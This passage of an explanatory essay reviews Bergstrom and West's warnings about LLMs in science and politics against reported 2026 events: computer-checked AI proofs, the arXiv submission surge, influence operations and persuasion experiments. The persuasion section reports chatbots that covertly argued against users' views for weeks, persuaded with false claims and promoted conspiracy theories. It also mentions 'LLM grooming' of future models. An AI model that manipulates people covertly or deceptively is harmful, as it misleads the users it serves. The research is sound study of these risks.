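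Bergstrom and West would object even to rigorous automated papers. A television factory exists to produce televisions, but papers only pass on the knowledge that research creates, so a hundred times as many papers would not mean a hundred times as much science. In their notes for instructors, Bergstrom and West suggest comparing Sakana's press release with Taylorism, an early-twentieth-century management doctrine that aimed to get the most output from each worker.

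Lesson 12 also describes a 2024 paper by Bader and colleagues on the surgical care of infants, which Bergstrom and West found while searching the publisher Elsevier's database for signs of LLM use. In the middle of the paper's summary, a sentence about treatment turns into an apology for having no patient data, "as I am an AI language model". The authors, the reviewers and the editor all missed it. The journal later retracted the paper, but Bergstrom and West report that it did so because the authors had not obtained informed patient consent, not because they had used AI.

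The case is some evidence against the view that existing norms are enough, because every norm that Bender, Bergstrom and West listed was in force and none stopped the paper. But one paper cannot show how often this happens.

### The proofs of 2026

In the PNAS debate, Bender, Bergstrom and West called LLMs "unlikely to outperform alternative technologies". On 20 November 2026, less than two years after the debate appeared, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis since Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate.

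Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and that independent mathematicians confirmed the steps the next day with several checking programs. After such a check, people only have to make sure that the theorem in the code is the Riemann hypothesis, as Yates explained in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026). MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof on 21 November.

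Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, working under one researcher, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, and the agents turned a known proof into a form that a computer could verify. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), reported the committee's complaint that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it. Bender, Bergstrom and West had expected trouble over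 credit, though not over a result this important.

Their forecast was wrong in mathematics, where a general-purpose LLM helped to settle the Riemann hypothesis, which no specialised tool had done. But their forecast was about "most tasks" in science, and mathematics suits LLMs unusually well because Lean can check an argument of any length without a laboratory. Lean is also a purpose-built tool of the kind they favour, and it checked Claude's work as the synthesis of real proteins checked the output of Baker's model.

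Alpöge says he guided the search for the Riemann proof from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This was not automated science of the sort Sakana advertised either. Claude's role sounds much like that of the collaborator Schulz's group described.

### More papers than people can check

The warning that LLMs would flood science with papers has held up better. Researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields post preprints on arXiv. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, writes that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions doubled over eight years, then nearly doubled again in two. If they had kept growing at the 2016–2024 rate of about 10% a year, arXiv would have received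 about 24,700 in September 2026, nearly 16,000 fewer than it did.

Boboris says AI tools are helping to drive the increase by making parts of research faster and easier. Submissions to the server's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years, according to 闻乐 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. That figure is harder to interpret because far more people now work on AI, in addition to using it as a tool. Moderators also noticed more "thin papers", which have little content, and more "salami papers", which are slices of what could have been a single study.

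On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, including rejected ones. Moderators had previously restricted people who submitted far more than one person could plausibly write, but AI has made it unclear how much that is. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap. The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large team can take turns. Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to show that the limit has failed.

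These figures don't measure how many of the extra papers are bad. The server allows authors to use AI as a tool, and some of the new work may be excellent. But somebody has to look at all of it, and September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Norms about honesty and authorship do little to reduce this load, which would grow even if every author behaved well. The server needed a new rule, but the rule restricts the number of papers and leaves authors free to use LLMs, so it does not contradict what Bender, Bergstrom and West said about bans.

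Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026). The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. The reported time savings are larger than Bender, Bergstrom and West led readers to expect, but the three were right to worry about checking. The growing backlog isn't necessarily nonsense, since it may hold good ideas waiting for laboratory time.

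### Proof without understanding

Lesson 12 ends with the principle that the point of science is to understand the world, not to fill libraries with papers. Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, made a similar argument about their own subject in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that AI companies were treating famous problems as a benchmark, when solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding it.

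Tao is not sceptical about the technology. The PNAS debate opens with his 2023 prediction that AI of about 2026, working with proof checkers and other software, would be a "trustworthy co-author". The medallists' complaint is similar to the one West and Bergstrom made about incentives in 2021. Both fit the economist Charles Goodhart's rule, given in Renstrom's article, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Universities made the number of papers a target, and the medallists think AI companies are doing the same with famous theorems.

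The Riemann proof, which arrived ten weeks later, illustrates the point. Alpöge released the code without a version for human readers. He had tried to produce one, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but not yet why, so the work is unfinished by Botvinick and Gershman's standard.

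The proof is still very valuable, because the hypothesis has consequences across number theory and mathematicians can rely on it whether or not they can follow the proof. This is a problem for Bergstrom and West's comparison with television sets, which treats human understanding as the only valuable product of research. A proof that nobody can read still establishes a fact, unlike an invented citation or a $15 paper with misreported methods. Mathematicians can also study the 17 million lines and look for a shorter argument, starting from Alpöge's account of the two ideas that he and Claude combined.

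## AI-generated misinformation in search, elections and democracy

West has warned since 2023 that generative AI will make news stories, campaign advertisements and search engine answers harder to trust. No program can check these line by line, as a computer can check a Lean proof.

### West's warnings in 2023

In May 2023 West told the Seattle-area public radio station KNKX that his biggest concern about generative AI models was that "they're basically B.S.-ers at scale" (*Sorting real from fake*). He expected scams to become easier and propagandists to flood the public comments on proposed policies, so that journalists and fact-checkers couldn't work out who was real. His "nightmare scenario" was an authoritarian government filling everything people see with one narrative. He acknowledged that people already produce plenty of garbage without AI, but said AI made it faster and cheaper to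 produce.

He returned to the subject on 27 October 2023 in a solo public lecture at Town Hall Seattle. In his abstract for the talk, *Generative Misinformation*, he wrote that AI might make the years before 2023 "look like the good old days". According to UW iSchool's *In UW public lecture, Jevin West discusses power and pitfalls*, he told the audience to be amazed, scared, critical and practical, in that order. He began with praise, calling the technology "magical" and comparing it to a magic show, which he enjoys even though he knows there is a trick. He was scared that propagandists could now aim videos at particular people "incredibly cheaply and at scale". Being practical meant accepting that the technology is here to stay. He let his own students use it if they disclosed how, though he worried that they were becoming "query engineers, not writers".

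West also told the audience that he had asked Galactica, Meta's short-lived science model, to define Brandolini's law. It described a theory about the efficiency of small economic units and attributed it to Gianni Brandolini, a professor at the University of Padua. All of this was wrong, and West said the chatbot "was bullshitting the bullshit principle".

### Search engines that write answers

A made-up definition does more damage at the top of a page of search results. In *Search engines post-ChatGPT*, Memon and West (2024) tested several search engines that had begun to write answers instead of only listing links. In November 2023 they typed "problems with abortion" into Google's experimental version and got a sound summary with a suitable source. When they typed "problems with abort", they got an answer saying that abortion quadrupled a woman's risk of infection, with a citation to an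 article in The Texas Tribune. The article had said nearly the opposite, that among women whose waters had broken too early, those who waited had a higher risk than those who ended the pregnancy.

Search engines produce such answers through retrieval-augmented generation. They find pages that match the query, extract relevant passages and give them to an LLM, which writes the answer. Developers proposed the method to reduce fabrication by basing answers on real documents. In the abortion example, the document was real and reliable, but the model attached its figures to the wrong group of women. Memon and West thought calling this a "hallucination" would overstate what LLMs can do, because the model had lost the context rather than created new information. They did use the word for outright inventions.

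They also asked about "Jevin's theory of social echoes", which does not exist. Perplexity and Arc Search explained it confidently and supplied citations. A traditional search engine would have had no matching page.

Memon and West call the underlying problem an "efficiency-reliability trade-off". A written answer saves users time by selecting and merging sources that they would otherwise have to judge for themselves from a list of links. Perplexity's chief executive had said that nobody needs ten blue links if a machine can answer directly. Memon and West replied that people need the links to see whether a claim comes from the BBC or a random blog. They feared that the answers' confident tone would raise users' trust just as the answers became less reliable. They also feared that search engines would index AI-written pages and draw on them for later answers.

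Counts of wrong citations support them, at least for the early systems. Memon and West cite a study of four such search engines by Liu and colleagues, which found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences. In March 2025 Bergstrom and West added newer figures from a Columbia Journalism Review report to their course, as the *Changelog* records. Commercial LLMs had cited incorrect or non-existent sources between 37% (Perplexity) and 94% (Grok) of the time. Those figures are too old to describe the products of late 2026. But *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), a study of Google Search, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, still found inconsistent answers to queries that meant the same thing, much as Memon and West had. It suggests that inaccuracies may come from relying on less popular websites.

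Alex Kotran, who works in AI education, is more hopeful. In *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, Kotran (2026) argues that social media rewards whatever holds people's attention, whereas a chatbot answers the question and its developers need accuracy to keep their business customers. People who ask a chatbot instead of scrolling through a feed may therefore get better information. This is compatible with Memon and West's argument, which compared written answers with a list of links. The effect on the public depends on whether chatbots replace scrolling through feeds or using search engines. Kotran cites a Pew survey in which 42% of American adults said they use chatbots to search for information.

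### Fake constituents and the falsehood firehose

In *Democracy*, Lesson 18 of their 2025 course, Bergstrom and West move from mistakes to deliberate abuse. They begin with the 22 million comments that the US Federal Communications Commission received in 2017 on its plan to repeal net neutrality, a set of consumer protections for internet users. Bots sent the vast majority. Nobody was going to write 22 million different messages, so the same texts appeared thousands of times, and investigators could spot the fakes fairly easily. An LLM can make every message unique. Other programs can add photographs of constituents who do not exist, or call an official's comment line in a convincing voice.

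Bergstrom and West call this a "man-in-the-middle attack on democracy", borrowing a computer security term for an attack in which someone secretly intercepts messages between two parties. In July 2026 they added that the United States is unusually vulnerable. Its members of Congress each represent more people than legislators in any other democracy except India, so few voters can know them personally.

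Bergstrom and West estimate that one person with a desktop computer and a few hundred dollars can fabricate a whole propaganda campaign aimed at voters, from the first news reports to opinion pieces and the comments underneath. The same person can buy personal data from brokers and have an LLM write a different message for each target. A propagandist may not care which lie people believe. In what Bergstrom and West call the "Falsehood Firehose", propagandists release masses of contradictory claims until the audience gives up trying to work out what is true.

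The pursuit of profit can have similar effects. In February 2025 Bergstrom and West added a passage on cheap AI-written news to one of their lessons. It gives the example of a Texas A&M professor who found that stories quoted her saying things she had never said. In September 2026 they updated another lesson with a link to a report on Russian campaigns that used deepfakes of celebrities to meddle in American elections. A deepfake is a synthetic image, recording or video that passes for a real person or event.

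In his 2023 radio interview, West hoped for ways to make people prove who they are, which is the obvious defence. In Lesson 18, he and Bergstrom point out that Saudi dissidents and gay teenagers in Tennessee have been able to speak safely on the internet because they were anonymous. If readers come to trust only authenticated authors, some of these people will have to stop speaking, and Bergstrom and West do not offer a solution.

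Their last two worries have little to do with misinformation. One is that citizens cannot find out the reasons when governments use AI to decide on loans, parole or social programmes. The other is that a few companies control the leading models, so their owners can influence what millions of people read. In May 2025 Bergstrom and West added the example of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which had begun bringing up "white genocide". They also warned of "LLM grooming", in which propagandists plant falsehoods online for future models to learn. They concede that control may become less concentrated. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model for anyone to use in January 2025, after reportedly spending about $6 million on training, compared with roughly $100 million for earlier leading models.

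### The case that supply hardly matters

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that most of this alarm focuses on supply, although demand limits how much misinformation people consume. Plenty is already freely available, and most of it goes unnoticed. The average internet user sees very little, while a small group of strong partisans and people with little trust in institutions seek it out and can already find as much as they want. People also have limited time to read posts, so additional AI-generated misinformation should change little.

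They are not very worried about better fakes either. Photoshop has long let people make convincing images, yet propagandists often prefer a real picture with a false caption. AI can also improve reliable journalism. Because people see far more reliable news than misinformation, they calculate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for misinformation to overtake it. The main cost of tailored messages is reaching people, and AI does little to reduce it. Studies of political advertising matched to a person's traits have found small effects at best.

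They admit that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with strong media. They also set aside the possibility that chatbots will befriend people and then misinform them, which they call "entirely speculative", as well as chatbots' unintentional errors. Memon and West found such errors in search, where users encounter them without seeking misinformation.

Simon and Altay (2025) report in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the predicted disaster did not happen in the elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half of the world's population could vote. They conclude that politicians' own willingness to lie and break norms mattered much more than AI. Persuading voters is hard by any method, and they cite a review by Kalla and Broockman of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, which found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate.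 They also worry that exaggerated warnings about AI may themselves reduce trust in democracy.

This reasoning is more convincing about mass propaganda than about fake constituents. A social media post has no effect unless somebody notices it, but an agency that invites public comments has to deal with the ones it receives. A million invented letters can mislead officials about public opinion without changing any citizen's mind. The disagreement about propaganda is over whether cheaper production changes what people believe or whom they trust, which researchers have now partly tested.

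### A persuasive machine needs a willing listener

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight paid hours to prepare. Compared with a chat about a non-political subject, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

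The experimenters then coached 43 of the debaters using the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

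Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted opinion change better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up. This is good evidence for West's fear of bullshit at scale, since the AI's advantage came from producing claims faster than a person could, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

AI also raised more money for charity than professional canvassers. Participants received a £1 bonus that they could keep or donate to Save the Children. Compared with those who had a neutral chat, participants who talked to AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. But most of the effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to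 1.9, and they could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders.

The participants had agreed to take part and typically talked for 14 minutes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, the second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

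The two studies support Simon and his colleagues on attention but not on persuasive power. AI can change people's minds when they argue with it, but few people do that without choosing to. Velez and colleagues tested one policy, so a chatbot that slanted its answers on many subjects for years might have a larger effect. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Simon now accepts that the models have become very good at persuasion, but doubts that this will easily turn into influence over real events. The blogger Karthik Tadepalli reached a similar view in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), after looking for signs of AI persuasion outside experiments and finding none.

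Persuasion can also work in favour of the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had LLMs argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after it had promoted a conspiracy than after it had debunked one. But a later correction reversed the damage. The developer's choices also make a large difference, as they do with confident guessing. An instruction to give only accurate information made the models much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

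### Propaganda and the 2026 midterms

Real campaigns have used AI mostly for office work. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described two of them, one Russian and one Iranian, whose accounts the company had banned. Antoniuk's (2026) *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* reports that the Russians ran a sham research centre in Latin America. They used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, but the centre's local employees, who apparently did not know whom they worked for, wrote much of the published research themselves. The Iranians invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles into about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written comments on social media drew little attention.

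According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI found that false stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. This fits the argument that the audience is the scarce resource. But OpenAI can see only what happens on its own service, so its reports would miss a propagandist who runs an open model on a private computer.

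Propagandists may not even be trying to change beliefs. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University studied 11 false stories about the Ukrainian president's luxuries, which a Russian campaign had spread through paid influencers. In one, his wife bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Almost nobody had used "Cartier" and "Zelenskyy" together before, so the researchers could measure the story's reach by counting posts on X that contained both words. They told Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that a new story took up on average about 8% of all talk about Zelenskyy on X in the following week. The count presumably includes people mocking or refuting the story, but they were still talking about a subject the Russians had chosen. Simon and his colleagues are right that attention is finite, but these campaigns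 show that a propagandist can still capture some of it. The campaigns relied on influencers, however, and AI-generated text does not replace them.

In the American midterm elections of November 2026, the AI-made material came largely from domestic campaigns. The New York Times counted at least $137 million spent on AI-generated advertisements by mid-October, according to Kotran. According to a passage quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), Republican campaigns and their allies produced more than 80% of the ads, often placing an opponent beside a polarising Democrat such as Hillary Clinton. The $137 million is less than 1% of the more than $15 billion that Simon and Altay give for the whole 2024 election cycle.

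Kotran also quotes Harvard's Ash Center, which knew of no standout case by late October in which deepfakes had significantly misled a group of voters. That is evidence against the most dramatic predictions, but it doesn't rule out small effects spread over many ads, or a fake that nobody exposed. Other threats to elections don't require AI. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Larry Norden of the Brennan Center, which studies election law, said that the president and his administration were repeating falsehoods about elections while cutting the support that had helped local officials keep elections secure.

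### Labels, lessons and prebunking

In 2023, West wanted watermarks on AI-made text and images, penalties for people who flood the internet with fakes, and officials who understand the technology well enough not to leave it to the companies. He said readers should slow down when a story is too good to be true, stirs their emotions or confirms what they already think, which he teaches as "Think more, share less". MisinfoDay, which he created, trains high-school students to recognise false information. He does not want people to become so cynical that they believe nothing, and he admitted that he could not say how much scepticism is right.

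Constant suspicion is also a burden. *Who Bears the Costs of Fake AI Images and Misinformation Online?* (Russell, 2026) describes communication research that treats AI fakes as a systemic problem and finds that leaving each person to deal with them alone has limits and drawbacks. *$137M spent on AI-generated midterm ads* (Etzioni, 2026) proposes a rule that would shift some of the work to advertisers. If the person shown in an AI-made ad did not agree to it, the ad would have to carry a plain label or stay off the air.

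The effect of labelling AI-generated messages may depend on what the label discloses. Hackenburg and colleagues note that, in earlier research, marking a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. But in the experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people were harder to persuade once they knew that the chatbot intended to persuade them. In one version, they saw the chatbot's exact instructions before the conversation began. A brief lesson can also help, according to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). Both results support the kind of teaching West does, though neither study tested MisinfoDay or his courses.

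AI can also do some of the teaching. In "prebunking", people read a weakened version of a false claim, together with the facts, before they encounter the claim itself. *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026) describes how researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and Caltech tried this with 4,293 registered voters before the 2024 election. Some voters read a short AI-written article about one of five election rumours, while others read about remote work and city planning. Everyone then read a persuasive article, adapted from one on the right-wing site Breitbart, that promoted the rumour.

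Confidence in the rumour rose by 0.43 points on a 10-point scale among voters who had read about city planning, and fell slightly among those who had read the prebunking article. The benefit was smaller but still present a week later. These changes are modest, and the researchers gave voters the article to read, whereas a real campaign against rumours could not count on people reading it.

During an election, experts normally don't have time to write a separate article for every new rumour. Once experts had refined the instructions given to the model, the AI-written articles worked as well as those that people had reviewed further. Bergstrom and West ask their students whether AI can make bullshit easier to refute, and this result is some evidence that it can.
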